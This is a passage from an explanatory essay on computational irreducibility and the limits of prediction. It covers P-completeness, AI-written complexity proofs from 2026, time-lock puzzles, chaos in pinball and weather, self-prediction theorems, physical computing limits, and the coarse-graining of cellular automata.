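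*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) overstates this result in several ways when it argues that, because Rule 110 is universal, finding a cell's state "requires simulating each step in sequence, without shortcuts".

The conclusion that no parallel computer can predict Rule 110 very quickly follows only if P differs from NC. Most researchers believe it does, but the question still appears to be open, even after the many AI-written proofs of autumn 2026. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, including a proof that any problem a randomised program can solve with very little memory can also be solved without randomness. In *Open No More* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow saw no progress in them towards settling whether P equals NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. On 24 November he wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on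 the same blog, that the latest breakthrough gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include P and NC.

Even if P differs from NC, parallel computing could save a lot of time. For lattice gases, *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* rules out at most those parallel methods whose time grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps, t, and only under another unproven assumption. A million steps of the gas might therefore take only about a thousand rounds of parallel work.

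P-completeness also limits parallel time rather than the total work a shortcut would save. The circuit value problem is P-complete, yet a single processor can solve it by evaluating each gate once, in about the time it takes to read the circuit. Running Rule 110 for t steps takes about t² cell updates, and its P-completeness doesn't rule out a method that needs only about t¹·⁵ operations. The proof relies on choosing the starting row, so it gives no bound for a fixed one, such as the single black cell in Wolfram's question about Rule 30.

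### Saving memory instead of time

A computation can have a shortcut in one resource but not in another. A program that runs for t steps might use up to about t cells of memory. In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed how to reduce this to about t / log t, and for 50 years nobody did much better for multitape machines. Williams then proved that about √(t log t) cells are always enough for these machines. Ignoring constant factors, a computation of a trillion steps needs about 25 billion cells with the 1975 method and about 6 million with Williams's.

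His method divides the run into blocks of b steps. Redoing a block requires only the machine's state at the end of the previous block and the latest contents of the few stretches of tape that the block uses. These come from earlier blocks, which depend on others in turn, so the dependencies form a tree with the final block at its root. The obvious way to evaluate the tree is to store partial results at every level, but this takes about t cells in total and so saves no memory. In 2024 James Cook and Ian Mertz found a way to evaluate such trees with far less storage. Williams applied it and chose b to minimize the total memory.

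The method takes more time because it recomputes the same blocks instead of storing them. For a trillion steps, the tree has roughly 158,000 levels. If each block depended on two others, a full tree of this height would have about 2¹⁵⁸⁰⁰⁰ nodes. The theorem saves space, so it doesn't help a forecaster who is short of time.

For Rule 30, the square-root method doesn't even save memory. The direct method takes 10¹⁸ updates to reach the billionth centre cell, but it stores only one row at a time, or about a billion cells. The square root of 10¹⁸ is also a billion, so both methods need about the same amount of memory.

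The result does lead to a new lower bound on time, however. Suppose a computer could solve every problem that needs only n cells of memory in n¹·⁹ steps. By Williams's theorem, it could then solve them all with only slightly more than n⁰·⁹⁵ cells, which contradicts a known theorem that more memory allows computers to solve more problems. So some problems that need only n cells take nearly n² steps on a multitape machine. The best comparable bounds before this were around n log n. One of these problems is deciding whether a given machine will halt on a given input without using more than k cells. Like the problems behind the time hierarchy theorem, though, this one is about predicting arbitrary machines.

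### Costs that AI systems proved in November 2026

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a lower bound for a much more natural problem. It concerns the permanent and the determinant, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. To get the permanent, take every way of choosing one number from each row and each column, multiply the chosen numbers together, and add up the products. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works out both for the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. The six products are 45, 84, 96, 48, 72 and 105, which add up to a permanent of 450. Subtracting the last three from the first three gives a determinant of 0.

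The determinant and the permanent of a table with 20 rows and 20 columns each combine about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The minus signs in the determinant allow Gaussian elimination to compute it in a few thousand operations. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the work required by the best known methods grows roughly as 2ⁿ for a table with n rows.

Aggregates are often easier to predict than details, but the permanent, a number computed from a square table, seems to be an exception. Suppose each row of the table is a worker and each column is a job, with a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere. There are fast methods for finding one way to give every worker a different job. The permanent is the total number of ways to do this, and Valiant showed in 1979 that computing it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

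Valiant also asked whether the permanent can be computed using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, with free reuse of intermediate results. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas for which such calculations exist, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. The new proofs show that VP ≠ VNP, so no such calculation exists for the permanent. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound that grows like 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3), and OpenAI's gives the same form with 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both proofs finish with diagonalisation, the technique used in the halting proof above, and both have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

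This limit depends on no unproven assumption, but it applies only to calculations that use addition and multiplication. A program can also work on the binary digits of the numbers with AND, OR and NOT. Gil notes that if P equals NP, some method using these operations must compute the permanent more efficiently than addition and multiplication can. Fortnow warns in a post on Computational Complexity that algebraic calculations could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so VP ≠ VNP does not settle P versus NP.

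He also mentions that any calculation in VP can be rearranged so that its longest chain of dependent operations grows only as (log n)², which should make people a little more cautious about P versus NC. Every efficient calculation in this algebraic setting is therefore also very fast in parallel, even if it first looks like a long sequence of steps. The rearrangement works because VP excludes formulas with extremely high powers, but ordinary programs have no such restriction.

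For two other problems, researchers now know almost exactly how good the best shortcut is. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved the exponent for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers is exactly 9/4. The textbook method takes about n³ operations, a method exists that takes barely more than n^(9/4), and none can have a lower exponent. For the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, the standard method since the 1960s takes about N log N operations. OpenAI proved that the minimum for methods built from simple linear operations is close to N times the square root of log N. For a million data points, no such method can beat the standard one by much more than a factor of 4 or 5, leaving aside constant factors and the small uncertainty in the exponent.

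### A shortcut for someone who knows the factors

Sometimes one person can predict a computation easily while everyone else apparently has to run it. None of these results covers that case. In 1996 the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner designed a puzzle with this property, to lock a message until the solver had done a set amount of computing. The solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number n, and the final remainder unlocks the message. The number n is the product of two large primes that only the puzzle's maker knows.

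Take n = 77 and start from 2. The first two squarings give 4 and 16. The third gives 256, which leaves a remainder of 25. Ten squarings produce

4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16,

so the answer is 16.

Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip most of this work. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 2¹⁰²⁴. By Euler's theorem, the remainders of the powers of 2 after division by 77 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 powers. Because 1,024 = 17 × 60 + 4, the number 2¹⁰²⁴ leaves the same remainder as 2⁴, which is 16 again.

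In this tiny example, a solver would soon notice that the remainders repeat in a cycle of four, and could jump ahead without knowing the factors. For a well-chosen n with hundreds of digits, the cycle is far too long to find this way.

In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of this kind, LCS35, to mark the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings with an n of 2,048 bits, and Rivest expected it to take about 35 years, allowing for computers getting faster. He knew the factors of n, so he could work out the answer with roughly 2,100 squarings, about 50 to reduce the exponent and about 2,050 to raise 2 to the reduced power.

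Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved LCS35 in April 2019. He had run the squarings for about three and a half years on one core of an ordinary desktop processor, averaging about 720,000 a second. By then, a team led by Simon Peffers was close to finishing the same calculation on a specially programmed chip, which needed about two months in total.

Neither Fabrot nor Peffers's team used a shortcut. Rivest knew exactly how many squarings the puzzle would take, but he misjudged how quickly people could do each one. Even an exact count of a computation's steps is therefore a poor guide to how many years it will take.

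Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can help only within a single squaring. But nobody has proved that a solver without the factors must do all the squarings one after another. The rearrangement of VP calculations doesn't apply, because t squarings raise the starting number to the power 2ᵗ, which is far too high for VP. A fast way of factoring n would also break the puzzle. Many encryption keys rely on numbers of the same size being hard to factor, and Zhang notes that by late November 2026 no laboratory had publicly demonstrated a break.

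The puzzle shows that the amount of computation needed for a prediction can depend heavily on what the predictor knows. The rule, the starting number and n are all public, so the solver has a complete description of the process. The factors of n add no new information, since n already determines them, but knowing them cuts the number of squarings by a factor of almost 40 billion. Anyone who claims that a process has no shortcut should therefore specify what they assume the forecaster knows. Rivest built a shortcut into his puzzle, but nobody built one into Rule 30 or the weather, and they may not have one.

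### Hardest inputs, large inputs and exact answers

Most of these theorems and conjectures concern the worst case. Fortnow's example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. On the hardest networks, nobody knows a method for such problems that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but a particular network may have features that make the search easy. P versus NP is still open, but Fortnow remarks in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that people are running out of practical problems, other than breaking codes, for which they would still need P to equal NP.

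Worst-case hardness isn't enough to make a cipher secure. As Zhang explains, breaking it must be hard for the keys that people actually generate. For most ciphers in use, including those based on factoring, this is assumed rather than proven. Showing that a typical weather pattern or training run has no shortcut would also require a result about typical cases, which worst-case theorems don't provide.

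The theorems also describe how work grows as inputs become very large, and they can guarantee little at ordinary sizes. If the unknown constant in Anthropic's bound for the permanent were 1, the bound would exceed n³ only for tables with more than 134 million rows, and n⁴ only for tables with more than 10¹⁹. For a table with 1,024 rows, it would guarantee about 3 million operations, when reading the table alone takes about a million. The best known methods need around 10³⁰⁸. New algorithms can also have little practical use. One refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the time needed to solve hard logic problems, but Fortnow expects that it will never beat the solvers people already use.

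The lower bounds for the permanent concern exact answers. In 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda showed that a randomised program can, with high probability, estimate the permanent of any table without negative numbers to within 1%, or any other chosen margin, in polynomial time. The program can therefore estimate how many ways there are to assign workers to jobs, even though no fast method for finding the exact number is known. Not every problem can be approximated this way, and it is often difficult to know how good an approximation can be. The P-completeness of Rule 110 also concerns an exact answer, the colour of a chosen cell, and does not establish how hard it is to predict the share of black cells in a row.

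## The view that physics limits any simulation of the world

Irreducibility and the theorems of complexity theory concern forecasters who know the rule and the starting data exactly. Forecasters of the physical world must also measure its present state, are part of the world they are predicting, and need matter, energy and time to run their computers. Only this need for physical resources is a limit on computing, and better hardware does little to make up for poor measurements.

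In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to it. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, ask how close an AI could come to this intelligence. They allow the AI unlimited intelligence, memory and computing power, as long as it obeys the laws of physics, and argue that chaos would still prevent it from predicting many things.

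### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works through a simplified version of the game. Three disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm between them. There is no friction, and the ball bounces off the disks without losing speed. The aim is to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball could be on either of two parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. The two paths meet the curved edge of a disk at slightly different places, where the direction of the surface differs by an angle of at least d/R. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so the bounce doubles this difference, and the two paths separate at an angle of at least 2d/R. By the time they have covered the 5 cm to the next disk, they are at least

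L × 2d/R = (2L/R) × d = 5d

apart. Every bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. If it starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, it reaches 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so one path could hit a disk in the centre while the other misses it completely.

The calculation is easy. Each bounce is simple geometry, and given the exact starting position, a laptop could easily follow the ball for 1,000 bounces by carrying about 2,300 extra binary digits. The forecast fails because the exact starting position isn't available, whereas for Rule 30 the obstacle is the amount of computation.

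The same reasoning gives a general rule. If a starting error ε grows in proportion to e^(λt), and the forecast is useless once the error reaches δ, the forecast lasts for a time

T = (1/λ) × ln(δ/ε).

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) gives this formula with an additional constant. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast errors grow. For the pinball, with time counted in bounces, it is ln 5, or about 1.6. Measuring the starting state five times more precisely extends the forecast by one bounce, and a thousand times more precisely extends it by about four.

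Heisenberg's uncertainty principle allows the position of something as heavy as a pinball to be known much more precisely than the width of an atom, which Heninger treats as the limit. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the error could be as small as roughly 10⁻¹⁷ m, ten million times smaller than an atom. This makes his exact figure doubtful but barely affects his conclusion, because the extra precision would raise the limit only from 12 bounces to about 22, and vibrating atoms in the ball and the disks would probably spoil the forecast sooner.

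### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

In the pinball game, better measurements always extend the forecast a little. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the weather is harder to predict. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he proposed that some fluids that follow exact laws are, for any observer, indistinguishable from ones that behave randomly. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes how errors spread from small eddies to larger ones. Errors double faster in smaller eddies, so even extremely good measurements give a forecast of limited length.

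*Why Can't We Predict the Weather More Than 2 Weeks in Advance?* (2019) uses the example of a forecast that becomes useless once its errors are 100 km across. If meteorologists improve the resolution of both the model and the observations from 10 km to 5 km, the forecast stays useful a little longer, and each further halving adds less time. For the type of turbulence that Lorenz emphasised, each halving should add about 63% as much time as the one before. If the first adds an hour, infinitely many halvings add only 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + ... = 2.7 hours.

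Halving the distance between grid points takes about eight times the computing, because it requires four times as many columns of air and twice as many time steps. A 50-million-fold increase in computing, equal to the growth in training compute between the first GPT model and GPT-6 Astra, would allow about eight halvings. On this model, those halvings would provide 97% of the extra forecasting time that any amount of computing could add. They would also require observations about 40 m apart throughout the atmosphere.

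*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early global model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere. More recent simulations put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

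Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a neural network trained on decades of past weather that runs far faster than a physics-based model. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. They compared each forecast with the actual weather, calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, and adjusted those numbers slightly. After hundreds of rounds of this, the error at ten days had fallen by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. In 61 cases, they adjusted the starting state to fit 32 days of weather, and those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33.

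This method can't forecast tomorrow's weather because it requires knowing the outcome in advance. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that suitable starting states exist. They argue that if small-scale errors made month-long forecasts impossible, no starting state should produce one.

However, a fit with about ten million adjustable numbers can also compensate for mistakes in the model. When Vonich and Hakim gave their improved starting states to a different neural network, Pangu-Weather, its error at day four fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In a follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they kept the original starting states and adjusted GraphCast instead. A correction with 90,112 parameters, about 0.25% as many as the model has, also cut the ten-day error by 86%. They now consider it uncertain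 whether their earlier result shows that the atmosphere itself is predictable for a month, because they can't tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins.

GraphCast is also poorly suited to testing Lorenz's idea, because tiny errors in it don't show the rapid early growth he described. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent models also struggle to reproduce this growth. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this weakness in learned weather models to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They trained networks on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times more accurately than one given all the variables at every step, and small errors in it grew about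 eight times more slowly than in the full system. Leaving out the small scales can therefore improve a learned model's forecasts of large-scale weather, but such a model can't show how soon small errors would ruin a forecast of the real atmosphere.

Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may have little effect on large-scale weather. They could be right, since the evidence for a limit near two weeks also comes largely from models, which have their own flaws. But their experiment hasn't overturned that limit.

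### Predictors that belong to the world they predict

In a two-part 1950 article on indeterminism in quantum and classical physics, Karl Popper argued that a predictor can't fully predict its own future even if classical physics is exactly true. He imagined a calculating machine that is given all the laws of physics and used to predict itself. The machine first needs a complete description of its present state, but storing that description changes its memory and makes the description out of date. Popper compared the machine to Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who writes his life story so slowly that he falls further behind every day. A second machine could predict the first from outside, but if the two interact, the pair can't fully predict itself. Popper later applied the argument to the growth of knowledge.

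The step about storing a description is weaker than it looks, because programmers can write programs that print their own complete text. But to forecast its own behavior, a machine with a full description of itself still has to work out what it will do before it does it, and if it simulates itself step by step, the simulation never gets ahead of the machine.

A prediction can also change what it predicts and still be correct. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can allow for its own effect. Suppose some voters turn against whoever is leading, so that a candidate whose published forecast is a share p gets 0.6 − 0.2p of the vote. If a pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 48%, but a forecast of 50% would come true. A correct forecast always exists if the result responds to the published share without sudden jumps.

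With yes-or-no answers there may be no such middle value. David Wolpert used this in 2008 to prove that every "inference device" has at least one question it can't be relied on to answer correctly. He used the term for something that someone can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the world, whether by observing, remembering or predicting. The main step in the proof is to ask the device whether its answer to this very question will be "no". "Yes" is wrong because the device didn't answer "no", and "no" is wrong because it did.

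Wolpert also proved that two devices can't both reliably predict each other if people can set them up independently. Someone could ask device A whether B will answer "yes", and ask B whether A will answer "no". A is right only if the two answers match, and B is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right.

The theorem holds under any laws of physics, even with unlimited data and computing power. Because it is so general, it guarantees very little. A device could fail on questions about its own answers and still predict every hurricane correctly. Ganguly makes a broader claim, that no reasoning system can work out, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead it can predict, but gives only a loose sketch of a proof. In a particular case, such as the pinball table, the horizon is easy to calculate.

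### How much computing physics allows

In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed and memory of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system can change from one state to a clearly different one. A system with energy E can do so at most 2E/πħ times per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If the whole kilogram became usable energy, E would be about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The machine could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits and would be far hotter than the centre of the Sun.

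This limit is far above what present computers can do. Even if each FLOP took a million elementary operations, Lloyd's machine could repeat the GPT-6 Astra training run more than 10¹⁷ times a second. In 2002 Lloyd estimated that the whole observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, on about 10⁹⁰ bits if one leaves out gravity.

How much these limits matter depends on how fast the work grows. With 10¹²⁰ cell updates, the direct method would reach about the 10⁶⁰th cell in Rule 30's centre column. In Sunehag's search for a secret string, each unknown bit doubles the work, so the same number of steps would cover only 398 bits.

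Exact simulation of matter reaches these limits even sooner. The quantum state of N electrons assigns a number to every combination of their positions, so describing it on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction takes 10³ᴺ numbers. The ten electrons of a single water molecule require 10³⁰ numbers, which at 20 bits each would nearly fill the memory of Lloyd's machine. Thirty electrons require 10⁹⁰ numbers, as many as there are bits in the universe.

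This limit comes from the computing resources that one way of doing the calculation needs. Chemists get useful answers about much larger molecules from approximations, and a quantum computer could in principle hold the 30-electron state in about 300 quantum bits. Lloyd's figures show that brute force will fail for some problems, but they don't rule out a better method.

### Steering instead of predicting

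Heninger and Johnson also apply their argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, so the brain might amplify atomic-scale uncertainty until it affects what someone does. An AI would then be unable to predict some human behaviour, which might make people harder to manipulate. Heninger and Johnson say it is still unknown how strongly chaos in the brain affects behaviour. They also accept that a chaotic system often has predictable statistics, although in some systems the statistics change unpredictably too.

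The obvious reply is that achieving a goal rarely requires a long forecast. Heninger describes how skilled pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at ramps that send it back. He thinks this illustrates the limit on skill, but a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *You can't predict a game of pinball* replies that control usually means avoiding chaotic situations.

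An agent that can intervene repeatedly doesn't even need to avoid the disks. If a camera locates the ball to within 0.1 mm, the uncertainty passes 1 cm after three bounces without intervention. But if the agent measures again and nudges the ball after every bounce, the error grows only to about 0.5 mm before the next correction, and the ball can keep bouncing between the disks indefinitely. Chaos also lets the agent steer with small nudges, because moving the ball by 0.1 mm shifts it by more than 1 cm three bounces later.

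Steering requires the agent to have constant access to the system and to correct errors faster than they grow. If the agent loses contact for a few bounces, it loses control, and other agents may be pushing the ball in different directions. Steering also doesn't help someone, such as a weather forecaster, who only wants to know what will happen without interference. It is a strong reply to the claim that chaos would make a very capable AI ineffective, but it does not change the limits on forecasting.

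Heninger and Johnson's argument also applies to humans, who can't predict chaotic systems either but still build bridges and plan harvests. To show that an AI could do little better, one would have to show that people have already found most of what is predictable. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that uncertain data, uncertain models and limited computing time restrict long-term predictions. But he points out that humans aren't necessarily close to these limits, and concludes that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence.

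For the weather, the gap can be roughly estimated. Heninger and Johnson put the useful range of present simulations at about ten days. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 study by Fuqing Zhang and colleagues, who found that cutting errors in the starting state to a tenth would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. An AI with more computing power but the same satellites and weather stations might gain much less than those five days. For human behaviour the gap could be far larger, and it may depend more on how well the predictor understands people than on how precisely it can measure them.

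## The view that missing ideas are the real limit

If forecasts of human behaviour depend more on understanding people than on measuring them, forecasters lack ideas, and more computing power won't supply them. Some physicists and philosophers think this is true far more widely, and they make two separate claims. One is that a process looks irreducible because people have asked the wrong question about it or haven't found the right theory, so better ideas could make it predictable. The other is that new ideas shape the future and nobody can forecast them, which limits what can be predicted.

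### Grouping cells into blocks

The best evidence for the hopeful claim comes from cellular automata. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) point out that Wolfram's argument is about predicting every detail, whereas physicists usually want to predict only large-scale features. They tried to find out how many of the 256 rules in Rule 30's family have large-scale features that follow a rule of their own.

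Their method of coarse-graining divides a row into blocks of N cells and replaces each block with one new cell. A fixed table, the projection, gives the new cell's colour for every possible block. They then look for a rule that updates the new cells correctly, which means that projecting and updating can happen in either order. If A is the original rule, B the new rule and P the projection, then for every starting row

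P(N steps of A on the row) = one step of B on P(the row).

They exclude any projection that gives all blocks the same colour, because it would always pass this test and carry no information.

Rule 102 can be coarse-grained in blocks of two cells if the projection is XOR. Take two neighbouring blocks, (p, q) and (r, s). After two steps, each cell is the XOR of its own starting value and that of the cell two places to its right, so the first block holds p ⊕ r and q ⊕ s. Projecting this block gives (p ⊕ r) ⊕ (q ⊕ s). Projecting the original blocks first gives p ⊕ q and r ⊕ s, and one step of Rule 102 then gives (p ⊕ q) ⊕ (r ⊕ s). The two results are equal because both are the XOR of the same four cells, so Rule 102 coarse-grains to itself. The new row has half as many cells and needs half as many steps, and it can be coarse-grained again in the same way.

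Some rules that look random also pass. Under Rule 146, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Checking the cases shows that three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, and so from nine in a row three steps earlier. We can replace each block of three cells with one new cell that is black only if all three are black. After three steps of Rule 146, a new cell is black exactly when it and both its neighbours were black before. That is Rule 128, one of the simplest rules in the family.

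The forecast is exact but gives little information. In a random row of a million cells, the longest black run is usually about 20 cells, and every step removes one cell from each end of each run. So after about ten steps the coarse row is almost certainly white everywhere and stays white, while the cells underneath go on changing in a way that looks random.

Rule 184 is more useful. It is a simple model of traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves one place to the right if the next cell is empty. Replacing each block of two cells with the number of cars in it (none, one or two) gives new rows that follow an exact three-colour rule and still show where the traffic jams are.

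### What the 240 successes amount to

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules, a figure they repeat in their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). The 16 rules they could not coarse-grain are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. Rule 154 belongs to a class that Wolfram considers simple, so a rule can lack a known coarse-graining without being irreducible.

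A later search confirmed most of this. Testing every projection for blocks of seven cells would take about 10²⁸ years at one projection per millisecond, so Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, filled in the projection table one entry at a time and abandoned a partial table as soon as it led to a contradiction. On a laptop, they covered all blocks of up to seven cells and found coarse-grainings for 236 rules. They presume that the four missing ones, Rules 37, 91, 164 and 218, need larger blocks. The search may also have missed them because it accepted only new rules with two colours, whereas Israeli and Goldenfeld also allowed more. Song and Grochow found no coarse-grainings for the original 16 either, and they list it as an open question whether those rules have any.

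The 240 successes include some that are nearly trivial. In Rule 110, the pattern white, black, white, black, white can appear only in the starting row. If the projection turns this pattern black and every other block of five white, the new row is entirely white after one step and stays white. Israeli and Goldenfeld admit that this is trivial. They also found richer versions of Rule 110, but these discard only details that make no difference later. With blocks of six, for example, 63 of the 64 possible blocks remain distinct, so the new rule is as complex as the old one.

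Later accounts have tended to drop this qualification. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) describes Rule 110 as becoming "a much simpler predictable system", and *Prediction* (2010) makes a similar claim. A row of white cells gives no information about the result of a computation running in Rule 110.

Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that limited computing power caused the 16 failures. The update table for blocks of N cells has 2³ᴺ entries, but the original rule's eight entries determine all of them, so a large table is full of regularities. With blocks of two and two-colour projections, about a third of the 256 rules passed, compared with about one in 16 million randomly filled tables of the same size. When they tested thousands of random rules with various numbers of colours, the share with at least one impossible pattern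 approached 100% as the blocks grew. Any impossible pattern allows a trivial success like Rule 110's. *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata* (Magiera and Dzwinel, 2014) also reports that coarse-graining succeeds much more often with larger blocks.

Rule 30, however, cannot be coarse-grained in this trivial way at any block size. Each new cell is left XOR (centre OR right), so every row has a possible predecessor. Choosing any colours for two adjacent cells and working leftwards produces one, because the known cells and the desired result always determine the next cell to the left. Rule 30 therefore has no impossible patterns. The other 15 resistant rules have none either, because in each of them one of the outer neighbours enters only through an XOR. A coarse-graining of Rule 30 would have to be of a different kind, and nobody has found one.

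This doesn't prove that Rule 30 has no predictable large-scale features. The test requires exact agreement for every starting row, but most useful descriptions in physics are approximate. It also considers only separate blocks, so it can't detect facts about a row as a whole. For example, *Software in the natural world* (2024) notes that Rule 150 never changes whether the number of black cells is odd or even. The nearly even split between black and white in Rule 30's centre column wouldn't count as a coarse-graining either.

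### Hashlife and repeated patterns

Coarse-graining gives up detail, but a new idea can also reduce the work of computing every detail, as faster methods for multiplying matrices have done. Hashlife does this for the Game of Life, where a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Nothing can spread faster than one cell per step, so a 256 × 256 square of cells determines the state of its central 128 × 128 cells 64 steps later, whatever lies outside.

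*Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* (Gosper, 1984) describes a program that stores this result along with the square. To find the result for a new square, the program combines 13 results for squares half as wide. It looks up any it has already computed, even if the identical square appeared at a different place or time. Identical squares share one entry, so an empty region 2³² cells wide needs only 33 entries, one for each size of square.

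When a pattern is repetitive, simulating it can take far less time and memory than computing every cell at every step. In *An Algorithm for Compressing Space and Time*, Rokicki (2006) ran a pattern called the breeder for a trillion steps in less than a second. The final pattern had about 1.3 × 10²¹ live cells, far too many for a computer to store individually.

Hashlife stops helping when large squares don't repeat. A 4 × 4 square has only 65,536 possible patterns, so the same ones recur often. A 16 × 16 square has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, and in a random-looking region two of them will almost never match. The program then spends time storing and looking up squares that it rarely reuses.

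One-dimensional automata allow a small saving even without large repeats. In *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, Natal and Al-saadi (2024) build a table that jumps several steps at once, with longer jumps for more distant target rows. This reduces the work for row n from about n² to n²/log n. Ignoring constant factors, the best table for the billionth row of Rule 30 would jump about 23 steps at a time and have about 140 trillion entries. Ordinary programs that pack many cells into one machine word are still several times faster at any reasonable size. Natal and Al-saadi estimate that a program using a 4.5-petabyte table would overtake them after running for about 60 years.

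Even in the Game of Life, it can take a long run to find out whether a pattern will become repetitive. Gosper wanted to know whether one pattern would keep travelling forever and leave a trail of debris. The debris became regular only after about 2,000 steps, with a period seven times the original one. Some similar patterns ran for several hundred steps and then fell apart. He thought experiment was probably the only way to settle such questions. Hashlife is a shortcut through the regular part of a pattern's history, but someone usually has to compute the irregular part first. Wolfram could accept all of this and call the regular part a pocket of reducibility.

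### How much irreducibility rules out

Tabatabaei Ghomi defends the hopeful claim without looking for shortcuts. He goes through several possible meanings of irreducibility and asks what each would actually prevent:

- If irreducibility is a version of the halting problem, it rules out only a single method that works in every case. Separate methods could still cover many cases each.
- If it means that no program's work grows more slowly than the process itself, as in Zwirn's definition, the limit is certain only for very large n. At small sizes, a program with a worse growth rate can be faster.
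- If it means that finding the exact answer is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP), a good approximate answer may still be easy to find. The shortest round trip through a hundred towns is an example.

On each reading, irreducibility rules out only perfect prediction, which no science achieves. Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that prediction comes in degrees, and illustrates this with the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Suppose it rains ten days in a row, and two forecasters each predict rain on six days and no rain on the other four. The forecaster who is always 60% confident scores 0.48, which is better than the 0.66 scored by the one who is always 90% confident.

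This is a good argument against inferring from irreducibility alone that nothing useful can be predicted, but it gives no reason to think that a useful prediction exists in any particular case. A forecaster who gives each colour a 50% chance in Rule 30's centre column will score exactly 0.5, and nobody knows how to do noticeably better at a distant cell without computing it. Each cell is one of two colours, so a prediction of its colour can't be approximately right. The guarantee for very large n also matters at finite sizes, because reaching the trillionth cell directly takes about 10²⁴ updates, more than most forecasters can carry out.

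Tabatabaei Ghomi goes too far when he says that irreducibility, however defined, disappears under coarse-graining. He cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, but they found no coarse-graining for 16 rules and only a trivial simplification for Rule 110, the only rule in the family that had been proved universal.

### Why a computer is different from a gas

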